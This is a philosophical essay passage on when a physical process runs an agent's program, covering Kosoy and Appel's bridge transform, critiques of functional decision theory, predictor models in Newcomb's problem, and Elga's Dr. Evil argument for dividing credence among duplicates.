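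They wanted this for an agent that describes the world impartially, as physics does, and then has to find itself in the description. Such an agent knows its own source code, so it can look for places where the universe runs that code on a given input. In Kosoy's example, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case where its program responds to the input "red room" by lifting the left arm with the case where its program responds by lifting the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

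The formal version starts with a hypothesis, Θ, which is a joint belief about physics and computation. Let Γ be the set of computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most members of Γ assign the wrong output to some programs, which is how the theory represents ignorance of mathematics. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states or histories. Θ is a belief about pairs of a computational universe *y* in Γ and a physical state or history *x* in Φ.

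Θ is a set of probability distributions (strictly, distributions whose weights may add up to less than one), and the agent evaluates its options by the worst member of the set. This lets the agent leave the probability of a program's output unspecified. According to a reply under Kosoy and Appel's post, the theory breaks down without that freedom, because nearly every program would count as always running.

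The bridge transform turns Θ into a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*). The new item, α, is a set of computational universes, namely those that the physical facts don't rule out. If all the members of α agree on a program's output, the physical world settles that output, and the universe runs the program. A weighting of triples belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions:

- it gives weight only to triples in which *y* is a member of α;
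- if we rewrite *y* by any rule we like, discard the triples in which the new *y* falls outside α, and then forget about α, the result is still in Θ.

The agent may change its mind about mathematics in any way the physical facts permit, and its original belief must allow for the result.

For example, suppose a lamp shows green or red. It is green with probability 0.9 if S returns "one" and 0.3 if S returns "two", and the agent has no idea which S returns. In triples where S isn't running, α contains both outputs, so we can rewrite all of these triples to "one" without discarding any, and their weights must then fit the first distribution. We can also rewrite them all to "two", so their weights must fit the second distribution as well. These triples can therefore have a weight of at most 0.3 on green and at most 0.1 on red. S fails to run with probability at most 0.4, so it runs with probability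 at least 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel prove the general result for one program with two outputs. The highest probability that the program isn't running is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. Total variation distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and *d* is 0.6 for the lamp.

If a rock warms in the same way whatever S returns, *d* is 0. Putnam's labels don't change this, because the calculation doesn't use them. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full if S returns one output and empty if it returns the other, so *d* is 1 and the universe certainly runs S.

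### Which worlds, but not which machines

This notion of running a program is much broader than Chalmers's. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains that 7 × 9 is running if anyone works it out on a calculator or in their head, or ever arranges 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid, so even a tiled floor can run a multiplication. By the same standard, S runs in any world with a reliable forecast of its answer, even if the predictor never executes S.

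The transform also doesn't locate a run within a world. In the two-call program, its output is that the universe runs S, without distinguishing call 1 from call 2. Kosoy defends this in the interview with Filan by arguing that the number of copies of an AI isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but we could move them into one room, replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or use one computer with thicker wires. Kosoy can't find a point where two copies become one. If Kosoy is right, there can be a fact about which worlds run S without a fact about how many times each world runs it.

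Programs whose output the agent already knows also pose a problem. If 2 + 2 is 4 in every computational universe in the agent's hypothesis, then 2 + 2 counts as running in every physical state, including the state of a rock. The same goes for S once the agent has worked out what S returns.

This makes running a program look like a fact about the agent's knowledge, a worry that Kosoy and Appel raise themselves. Their partial answer is that an agent that has learned a hypothesis is part of the physical world, so its memory now carries the facts it has learned. A second agent who knows that the first is rational has to agree that those facts have left a physical trace. They hope for theorems about when such agents must agree, but don't have any yet.

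The worry is serious because the bridge transform's result depends heavily on Θ. Someone who believed that the rock's temperature varied with S's output would conclude that the rock runs S, and the transform wouldn't correct them. Kosoy's agent is supposed to start with a noncommittal belief about how computation and physics are connected and then learn from evidence. This is still an improvement on Putnam's labels, which are compatible with any evidence.

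Kosoy and Appel also use the transform to decide which calls an agent is responsible for. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) is responsible even for a simulation of itself that wakes up with false memories. They think such an agent could never trust its memory enough to learn. Their own agent is responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also ran the agent at every earlier stage of that history. They call this definition tentative.

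### A universe that can only improve by running more

The oddest feature of the theory is that the transform can establish that a program runs, but never that one doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that any description of the world might be coarse, and a finer one might reveal further computations. For example, we can describe a room in terms of furniture, then atoms, then quantum fields, and there may be an even finer level that we don't know about.

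If an agent also judges by the worst case, then wanting a program not to run has no effect on its choices, because the worst case is always that the program is running, whatever the agent does. The only preferences that can affect its choices are those under which running more programs is never worse. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It could see neither, only red, only green, or both in different branches. The principle requires "neither" to be the worst of these four possibilities and "both" the best, however unpleasant the green room may be. A selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make matters worse. An agent that cares about the whole world must treat the destruction of everything as the worst outcome.

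Most people don't have preferences like these. One commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the framework could then model humans as agents. The reply began, "The short answer is, I don't know." A later review at the top of the post calls the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every known solution involves "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy and Appel suggest, among other things, that humans aren't perfect physicalists, or that people who seem to prefer death are never quite certain that death is the end and really prefer a small chance of an afterlife.

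Ogren changes the mathematics instead. His "conservative" bridge transform starts with the weightings in which the fewest computational facts leave a physical trace, and adds only what is needed for consistency. It can imply that a program isn't running, so the monotonicity principle no longer applies. If the rock behaves the same way whatever S returns, the transform gives the desired answer that the rock doesn't run S.

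This has a drawback, which Ogren gives in a footnote. If an agent knows nothing about how computation relates to physics, the conservative transform turns its ignorance into confidence that the two are unrelated. If the agent then learns some mathematics, the new result includes a possibility that the old one excluded, though learning should only rule possibilities out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. An agent therefore has to choose between never being sure that a program is absent and sometimes being sure for no good reason. The first option is rather disappointing given Putnam's argument, because we could never say that the rock doesn't run S, even though the option doesn't imply that it does.

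### What program are you?

Chalmers accepted that one process runs many programs, as long as it doesn't run all of them. But a theory that has you choose as if you controlled your program's output must also specify which program is yours. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2009.

Hanson argued that we can describe any physical object as a program working on some data, and that we can draw the line between the two almost anywhere. At one extreme, your program is the laws of physics and your data is the positions of your particles. Every other object runs the same program, so you should choose as if you controlled all of them. At the other extreme, your program is your exact physical state and there is no separate data, so you control only yourself. There are an astronomical number of other divisions between these extremes, each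 with its own implications for how you should choose.

The descriptions in Hanson's problem are all true and don't depend on strange labels. Your body does obey the laws of physics, and it is in its exact physical state. Chalmers's conditions can't solve this problem because they exclude only false descriptions.

Yudkowsky replied that you can use several descriptions at once. If you type 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator, it shows 6. You can take this as the fact that 3 + 3 is 6, as the fact that 3 + 3 is even, or as a fact about what this arrangement of transistors does. You may learn something different about a second calculator from each description, but the descriptions will never contradict one another if you reason correctly. On his account, talk of "the same computation" is a simplification. The agent supposes that the particular formula that picks out its best action has a certain value,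 then infers whatever follows about everything else.

This deals with Hanson's first extreme. If you suppose that you take one box, you can infer nothing new about the laws of physics, and so nothing about the moons of Jupiter, as long as both choices look compatible with those laws. You can infer something about a predictor that has worked out your choice. You get the right answer in both cases without deciding which program you are.

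Yudkowsky asked for a case where it would still matter which computation an agent took itself to be. Dai offered a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. His players run similar but not identical programs, and he asked whether one of them should think of itself as controlling both moves. He added that he wouldn't need an answer if he knew what to infer about the other player from his own choice. Yudkowsky pointed out that an onlooker who learned one player's move would face the same problem, so it wasn't specific to his theory.

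That seems right, but it moves the problem without solving it. Nobody in the exchange had a theory of how to reason from suppositions about mathematics that may be false, and Yudkowsky said that TDT assumes a "magic module" that can do it. He also left open what an agent should do if it can only approximate his formula, as is presumably true of every real agent.

Dai's main, more modest reply to Hanson was that a decision theory can take the division into program and data as an input, just as evidential decision theory (EDT) takes prior probabilities and causal decision theory (CDT) takes facts about causes. He noted that CDT also requires specifying who the agent is. CDT could treat the four pairs of moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma as the agent's options, but everyone assumes that the options are the agent's own two moves. And an agent's designer will normally have separated its program from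 its data already.

Hanson objected that the division rarely seemed obvious to him, even in his own case, and that a theory of how agents ought to choose will need a theory of identity if identity is central to it. Another participant complained that people use the word "prior" to avoid hard questions, and argued that game theorists would never have discovered Nash equilibrium if they had been content to put prior probabilities on their opponents' moves.

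A third proposed that the program is whatever we can control fully and hold constant across all the situations in a problem, and the data is everything else. Where the boundary falls then depends on the question. For a company facing a market, the program can be the company's whole decision process, but for someone worried about office politics, it has to be only their own. This fairly describes how people set up such problems, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question, which was about what we control.

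Dai's reply is a good defence of his decision theory, but it means giving up facts about location. If the division is an input, two theorists can divide the same body differently and find its program in different places without either being wrong.

### Two calculators

In a 2019 critique, William MacAskill used this difficulty to argue against functional decision theory (FDT). He imagined an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land, identical except that the foreign one displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5, while for 2 − 6 they display −4 and 4.

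If the minus sign means the same thing in the foreign land as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reports the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is right, only two physical processes and our interpretations of them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's model of it. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation of the model and two boxes under another, and no fact would settle which interpretation is right.

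The argument has some force against the theory as Yudkowsky and Soares usually state it, since they say that two systems depend on the same function when both compute that function. But Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson applies here almost unchanged. Anyone who knows how the two calculators work can see 5 on one display and infer −5 on the other, whatever the signs mean. We can build the foreign calculator into Newcomb's problem by making the predictor's model print the opposite of S's answer:

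```
def world():
    forecast = opposite(S())          # "one" becomes "two", and vice versa
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "two" else 0
    choice = S()
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

This predictor fills the box when its model prints "two". S still gets $1,000,000 for "one" and $1,000 for "two", so it should take one box. If we change the second line so that the predictor fills the box when the model prints "one", S gets nothing for "one" and $1,001,000 for "two", so it should take both. The right choice depends on how the model's output affects the box, which is a physical fact, so we don't have to decide whether "two" on the predictor's screen *means* two.

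Kosoy and Appel have an example with the same structure. In one hypothesis the physical state is a copy of a program's output, and in another it is the reverse. The universe runs the program under both hypotheses. The state can stop carrying information about the output only if we mix the two hypotheses equally and leave no physical trace of which one is true. So the foreign convention does harm only if the agent doesn't know which convention is in use and couldn't learn it from anything in the world.

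MacAskill could reply that this replaces one obscure notion with another. To say that the display depends on a function's output, we have to make sense of what would follow if the output were different, which brings back Yudkowsky's magic module. This is a reasonable complaint about an unfinished theory, but it differs from the complaint about the calculators, and it doesn't make the answer depend on how we read a symbol.

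His example is a bigger problem for the idea that programs have locations. If we may label outputs as freely as we label internal states, the predictor's machine runs S under one labeling and a program that returns the opposite of S under another. Both descriptions are true, so the number of runs of S in that world depends on which labels we choose. This doesn't matter to an agent that only needs to know what depends on its choice, but an agent that wants to divide its belief among the runs of S has to know how many there are.

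## When does a predictor's model of an agent count as a run of that agent?

To count its runs, an agent in Newcomb's problem has to decide whether the predictor's model is one of them. This was easy in the two-call program because the predictor called S. But a predictor can also predict the choice correctly by modelling only a small part of the agent, or by knowing some fact about it that has little to do with how it thinks.

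### From simulation to guesswork

An exact simulation reproduces more of the agent than any other kind of model. It starts from the same inputs and goes through the same steps, so any thought the agent has also occurs in the simulation.

A different program can give the same outputs as S, as in Nesov's variant, without sharing any of the steps in between. The extreme case is a lookup table that pairs every possible input with S's answer, so a predictor only has to find the right line. But unless whoever filled in the table was extraordinarily lucky, they had to work out what S would answer.

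A coarse model leaves out most of the agent and keeps the part that determines this choice. If someone always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, the predictor needs to know how they calculate it and what they believe about the boxes, but it can ignore their childhood and taste in music.

A predictor can also prove what the agent will do. Suppose S adds up the first million odd numbers and takes one box if the total is a perfect square. S performs about a million additions, but the predictor knows that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so it can prove in one line that S will take one box. This proof has almost nothing in common with S's calculation. Another proof might go through S's code line by line and state the result of each step, which is a simulation in a different notation. We could gradually turn the long proof into the short one by skipping a little more of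 the working each time, and there is no obvious point at which it would stop being a simulation.

The simplest way to predict an agent is to make a statistical guess. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor only asks where the agent is from. In another example, the predictor paints the transparent box green because it knows that green is the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, since a predictor only needs to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem. These predictors share none of the agent's reasoning, though they may know about something that influences it.

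Genes are a better test than nationality of whether a merely statistical connection should matter, because most people don't know which genes they carry. An agent who knows that he is Scottish, and that the predictor looked at nothing else, can already work out what is in the opaque box. His choice gives him no further evidence, so even evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking both boxes. But if the predictor tests for a gene that strongly disposes its carriers to take both boxes, and the agent doesn't know whether he has it, then taking one box is evidence that he lacks it, and EDT may recommend one-boxing.

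### Omicron

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory (FDT) with Yudkowsky, discussed coarse models in notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had argued that people can in some sense control events they have no causal influence on. He imagined two deterministic copies of an agent, light-years apart, who receive identical inputs and each have a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too.

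Soares accepted this when the copies are complete, and would say that both are you. But he thought Newcomb's problem didn't require complete copies, and invented Omega's little sister, Omicron, to show why. Omicron can easily predict whether you will take one box, even though she can't predict what you would draw on the whiteboard.

Omicron contained your decision procedure for one simple problem, but not the rest of you, such as the feeling of wind on your face or this morning's train of thought. Soares therefore claimed that the procedure, rather than he personally, controls what Omicron put in the box. He said he is a much larger thing that contains the procedure.

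He compared this to arithmetic. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and you place a bet based on the answer. Later, somebody else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and one step of this longer calculation is to check whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation was responsible for your bet, even though the step it shares with your calculation was.

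Carlsmith replied that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his decision procedure, he would still feel that he controlled something very far away. Soares asked him to consider a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a lone hunter does better to chase a hare. If the two of them played, Soares argued, they would probably do the same small calculation and make the same choice without either controlling the other. If they were instead offered a bonus for drawing identical pictures that would make a child laugh, they would probably fail, because a drawing also depends on everything else about a person. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and suspected that the remaining disagreement was mostly about words.

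How much of you a predictor has to model also depends on how you make the choice. Soares pointed out that far more of a person affects their choice in Newcomb's problem if they are still torn over it than in his own case, including their temperament and the last argument they heard. Omicron might predict such a person badly. Some choices are hard to predict even with a model as good as your own recent self. The researcher Tobias Baumann went back to 25 positions with no obvious best move from chess games he had played the month before. He expected to choose the same move about 80 per cent of the time, but did so in only 10 positions.

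### Could I be it, or does it depend on me?

There are two natural tests for whether a model is a run of the agent, and Omicron's model passes only one of them.

By one test, a model of me counts as a run of me if, for all I can tell from my experience, I could be it. A model too crude to be conscious fails this test because nobody could be it. A model also fails if its experiences differ from mine, since I can then tell that I am not it. For example, Omicron's model does not feel the wind, so anyone who feels the wind on their face can rule out being that model.

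In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader relayed to Schwarz the suggestion that a blackmail victim might be a merely hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real one. He was discussing versions that nobody runs, and for those his answer is hard to fault. It would be less reassuring if he might be an exact simulation, because the simulation would give the same answer with the same confidence.

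The other test is dependence. A model counts if its output would be different if mine were, whether or not the two are causally connected. It doesn't matter what the model is made of or whether it feels anything. Cooper and colleagues consider predictors that don't simulate the agent and suggest something close to this test, that an agent should perhaps identify with other things by behaviour or function alone. An agent that is sure the prediction will match its act would then treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

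The tests agree about the ends of the scale but come apart in the middle:

| Method | Could the agent be it? | Does it depend on the agent's output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact simulation | Yes, if a simulation can be conscious | Yes |
| Different program, same outputs | Perhaps, but hardly if it is a lookup table | Yes |
| Coarse model of the decision | Probably not | Yes, for this decision |
| Short proof | No | Yes |
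| Guess from a trait | No | No, or only slightly |

### Demski and Leong

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Chris Leong, who also writes on decision theory, debated at length online whether the two tests are the same.

Demski was attracted to the view that a simulation of you and a piece of abstract reasoning about you are equally instances of you if they predict you equally well. Suppose we built one mind that reasoned about which instance it might be, and another that reasoned only about what depends on its output. If no question we could ask them would reveal a difference, he thought, we should stop distinguishing the two subjects. He compared this to discovering, within pure logic, a structure that behaves exactly like the natural numbers. We could insist that the natural numbers are really something else, but it would be hard to say what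 we gained. He didn't claim to know that the view was right, and he later explained that he was talking about being an instance and was unsure what to say about consciousness.

Leong objected that a perfect predictor might work from your high-level properties, with nothing inside it detailed enough to be conscious. When you consider a different choice, you should consider that everything dependent on that choice would change too, but it doesn't follow that you could *be* any of those things. Leong preferred a theory that accepts any criterion of consciousness, or even just a list of conscious beings, and works out the rest. If Demski is right, the list would include everything that depends on you, and the theory would give his answers. Otherwise, we could use a different list.

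Demski thought the need for a list itself counted against the theory. The theory would let choices depend on a property that a lump of matter might have or lack for reasons irrelevant to the decision, as if it mattered whether the money was on a wooden table or a metal one. He imagined the two of them writing a software library for decision theory. Leong wanted it to call a separate consciousness library that users could replace, but Demski couldn't see where in the code the call would go. He also didn't know what else could settle which things are instances, and worried that without a link to dependence the question might never be settled.

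Leong thought Demski gave simplicity too much weight. The theory with a replaceable list looks more complicated only because it covers more possibilities, and once we assume Demski's view of consciousness, the two theories are equally simple.

Leong then offered a counterexample. Suppose a trustworthy source tells you that a sealed box will give the same output as you. The box is a simple device that either always prints "true" or always prints "false", and you don't know which. Your answer therefore tells you what the box will print. Someone else, facing a completely different problem, could be linked to the same box in the same way. Would the box then be having both people's experiences at once?

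Demski replied that he meant only that anything dependent on you has you somewhere in its computation, if we include its past. A transcript depends on what you said, and you had to speak for it to exist, but nobody thinks the transcript is conscious. Similarly, whoever guaranteed that the box would match you must have predicted you and then picked a box with the right answer, so the copy of you is in the process that chose the box. Leong had already complained that "inside its computation" has a weak sense that is easy to defend and a strong sense that makes the view interesting.

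Leong then revised the example so that you can't inspect the predictor, only a second program that has certified it as accurate. Demski used this set-up to build a harder case. The predictor tells you that the direction in which you are about to turn your head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid. You don't know the orbit, so your next movement will be evidence about it, though there is surely no copy of you in the asteroid's past. Demski admitted that this was a difficulty. He suspected that the predictor had first worked out which way you would turn and then looked for an asteroid to match. But by the time you choose, you know which asteroid it is, and its orbit seems to vary with your choice. Demski ended by asking what kind of "varies with" his view required. He also noted that he could always narrow what counts as dependence to avoid accepting a strange new instance.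 Leong said he would be very surprised if the two notions matched.

I think Leong is right about identity. The sealed box shows that a thing can reliably match your output without being anything you could be, and Demski concedes this in the weaker claim. A copy in the box's history might be you, but that doesn't make the box itself something you could be. The asteroid shows that a known correlation isn't enough for dependence either. If you had been going to turn the other way, the predictor would have named a different asteroid, and this one would have stayed on its course. So the test for dependence has to be about what would have been different rather than what you would infer.

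Demski has the stronger argument about choice. Suppose two predictors always make the same forecasts, but only one uses a conscious model. An agent that wants only money has the same payoffs with each, so it's difficult to see why it should take one box from one predictor and both boxes from the other. Yet a causal reasoner that takes one box only because it might be the model would have to treat the two predictors differently in this way. Consciousness can still matter to an agent that cares about what its copies feel, but the agent's preferences already cover that, so a decision theory doesn't need a separate list to account for it.

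### A small change and a different verdict

The dependence test has its own problem if dependence is all-or-nothing. MacAskill argues that FDT treats predictions very differently from mere statistical regularities, even though no sharp line separates the two.

MacAskill gives two versions of the argument. In one, a physical condition such as a brain lesion tends to make people take one box and also tends to cause money to be in the opaque box. No predictor is involved, so an agent following FDT takes both boxes. He then changes the case so that the lesion affects the money through another person, who sees from the lesion that the agent will take one box and so fills the opaque box. He presumes that FDT's defenders would now want the agent to take one box, and asks why involving a person should make such a difference.

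The defenders needn't accept this description, because the presence of another person makes no difference in itself. If the person checks for the lesion and consults a chart, the forecast depends on the lesion and not on anything the agent concludes, so taking both boxes is still right by FDT's standards. If the person works out how someone with this lesion would reason about the boxes, the forecast involves the agent's decision procedure.

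This reply does not apply to MacAskill's other version, which starts with the simple lesion and makes the process that fills the box slightly more complicated at each step, until it has become a full predictor. At some step, FDT's recommendation must switch from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could alter what it is rational to do.

One response is that dependence comes in degrees. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski supposes that you are Scottish and that 10 per cent of Scots, including you, grew up with a fairy tale that has something to do with why you take both boxes. If you had reasoned your way to the opposite choice, perhaps the others who grew up with it would have too. A forecast based on nationality would then depend slightly on your choice, though perhaps not enough to change what the predictor does.

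Cooper and colleagues have a convenient way to write this down. They use a dependence function, which takes the probability that the agent performs an act and returns the probability that something else in the world performs it. They use it for what the agent believes about other parties, given its own policy, but it can represent logical dependence just as well. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

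F(p) = b + s · p.

A predictor that is right three quarters of the time has *b* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5. An exact simulation has *b* = 0 and *s* = 1, and a guess that in no way depends on the agent has *s* = 0. The agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000 · (b + s · p) + 1,000 · (1 − p),

so switching from two boxes to one changes it by 1,000,000 · *s* − 1,000 dollars. One-boxing is better when *s* is greater than 0.001.

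The recommendation still switches abruptly, but this is harmless. At *s* = 0.001 the two options are worth the same, and just above that point one-boxing is better by a few dollars. EDT has a similar switch when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and few people object to this. In Demski's example, if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, *s* is 0.1 and one-boxing is worth $99,000 more. If it instead fills the box whenever most Scots take one box, and 70 per cent of them do, a shift of ten percentage points either way doesn't change whether the box is filled, so the agent should take both boxes.

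The discontinuity would be serious if *s* jumped from 0 to 1 when the predictor's program became similar enough to the agent's. One small change would then raise the value of one-boxing, relative to two-boxing, from −$1,000 to $999,000. So the reply from degrees works only if there is a principled way to assign values of *s* between 0 and 1, and nobody has supplied one. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT requires a theory of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would be true if something impossible were true, and that FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

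Demski also proposed that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against a predictor that only looks at traits such as nationality. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. This reply is less convincing for nationality, since an agent who knows what the predictor looked at has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. It is more convincing for genes, where EDT and FDT recommend different choices.

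### How far does dependence reach?

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, explains why the missing theory matters. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. In such reasoning, whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were, and everything follows from a contradiction. If we suppose in this way that S returned something it doesn't, we can conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would be full, and that it would contain a round square. By the dependence test, every object in the universe would then count as a run of S.

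As Schwarz reads FDT, its followers ask what would happen if FDT itself recommended a different act, so the supposition also covers everyone else who has ever followed it. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. On this reading, FDT therefore tells him to have children, although nothing he does can change the fact that he already exists.

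Soares's distinction lets us avoid saying that the son was present before his own conception, because the father's deliberation contained only a procedure they share, not the son. The distinction doesn't address Schwarz's actual complaint, that the advice is bad.

Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't use the more modest supposition that *I* am the kind of agent who chooses this act. This requires no impossible mathematics, since such an agent could easily exist, and no assumption about the father. A predictor who has studied me would still make a different forecast if I were a different kind of agent. But if I were the kind of agent who takes one box, I might also have different genes. So it's not clear that the modest supposition would distinguish a model of my reasoning from a genetic test, which was the purpose of the dependence test.

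### Twins in different shoes

A model can also reason exactly as the agent does while seeing something different. Take two identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, she gets 5 and her sister gets 0. One twin is wearing red shoes and the other blue, and they know this. The colour has no bearing on how they reason:

```
def S(observations):
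    return decide(payoffs(observations))
```

If a run of me must have the same observations as I do, neither twin is a run of the other, because the twin in red can tell which one she is by looking down. But `decide` receives the same payoffs in both cases and returns the same answer, so by the dependence test each twin contains a run of the other's decision procedure. As with Omicron, this shared procedure is only part of a person.

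Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish exact copies, which have all the agent's observations, from decision-theoretic copies, which act as the agent does in every relevant situation. Their main framework leaves out observations, so it treats both kinds alike. They also allow copies whose options have different labels. If the agent chooses between boxes while its counterpart chooses between two doors, a "transformation function" translates one choice into the other.

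It seems silly that a pair of shoes should decide whether an agent cooperates or defects, which favours the dependence test here. But the agent's procedure won't always ignore the shoes. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a perfect simulation of an agent in red shoes, except that the simulated shoes are blue, and the agent knows this. The agent can adopt the policy "one box in blue shoes, both boxes in red". The simulation takes one box, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Under this policy the model no longer matches the agent, so the agent's choice in red shoes doesn't affect the forecast. UDT1.1, Dai's revised theory, would recommend this policy because it chooses a complete mapping from observations to acts.

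The twins can't use their shoes in the same way. If the twin in red shoes reasons from the difference in colour that she should defect, her sister will reason the same way with the colours reversed, so they both defect and get 2 instead of 3.

Schwarz raises a general version of this problem. He asks whether, when we suppose that FDT had answered one problem differently, we may hold fixed its answer to another. If we may, the twin in blue shoes doesn't depend on the twin in red, since they have different inputs. If we may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. For the twins, we can answer this from the code, because both calls to S lead to the same call to `decide`, but for people there is usually no code to consult.

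What the model is shown can even reverse a verdict. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take either the left box, which is free, or the right box, which costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. Such predictors err once in a trillion trillion times. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, next to a note in which the predictor explains that she foresaw the agent taking the right one. According to MacAskill, under FDT the agent should take the left box and burn to death, because if its algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too and there would be no bomb.

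One commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in the left box, it would have taken that box, which was free and safe. The predictor should then have left the bomb out, so if the agent sees one, the predictor must have made one of her rare mistakes. The agent's response to seeing a bomb played no part in the forecast, so the agent should pay the $100, as updateless decision theory (UDT) also recommends. MacAskill's alarming result follows only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

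## How should belief be divided among several runs?

An agent may know which processes are runs of it without knowing which of those runs it is. An even split of credence between the two calls to S in Newcomb's problem seems natural but is surprisingly hard to argue for. What the agent should believe is even harder to say if a coin toss decides how many runs there are.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

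The best-known argument for an even split is in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (2004). In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable moon base when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

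Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender. If Dr. Evil tells himself that he is safe on the moon and that Dup is just unlucky, Dup will be telling himself the same thing. Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. He thinks it would be absurd to extend this to different possible worlds, because you would then have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat as to being an ordinary person.

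Elga argues for the principle using the example of a man called Al. Overnight, researchers duplicate Al and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The result of the toss affects nothing. When Al wakes up, he should be 10 per cent confident of heads, and finding out that he is Al rather than the duplicate shouldn't change this.

Now suppose the coin decides who wakes up. If it lands heads, the researchers wake Al and leave the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails they do the opposite. Elga claims that whoever wakes up should still be 10 per cent confident of heads, since he has learned nothing that bears on the toss. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al in the version where both wake up. If he then learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads would become

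0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This is 0.1 only if *a* is 1/2. If *a* were 0.9, for example, it would be 0.5.

By the formula, saying that Al should stay at 10 per cent amounts to saying that he should split his credence evenly, so anyone who doubts the second claim can doubt the first. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, gives a reason to doubt the even split. On waking, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He had a good reason to assign a probability to heads, but he has no such reason to assign one to being Al. It isn't obvious whether he should now give being Al the same probability as heads or stop assigning a probability to heads.

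Weatherson compares Al to Jane, who knows nothing about horses but knows that Mack rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that the die landed on 2 was exactly 1/6, but her ignorance about the horses may now make it vague. Al could respect the symmetry between himself and his duplicate by giving each hypothesis about which one he is the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of a single number.

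This seems to me a good reply to Elga's argument, but it doesn't give Dr. Evil a probability to use in the decision he has to make within ten minutes.

Weatherson also shows that Indifference gives conflicting results when there are infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan, all immortal, and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each copy has her serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right leg, both in invisible ink. If Morgan learned that her left number was 57, Indifference would make her certain that her right number was larger, because only 58 of the infinitely many possibilities are 57 or less. If she instead learned her right number, Indifference would make her certain that her left number was at least as large. A defender of Indifference can restrict it to finite cases, which would still cover most predictors.

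Elga himself worries that Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it *does* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and the fate of the Earth would then depend on who could build more brains.

### Sleeping Beauty

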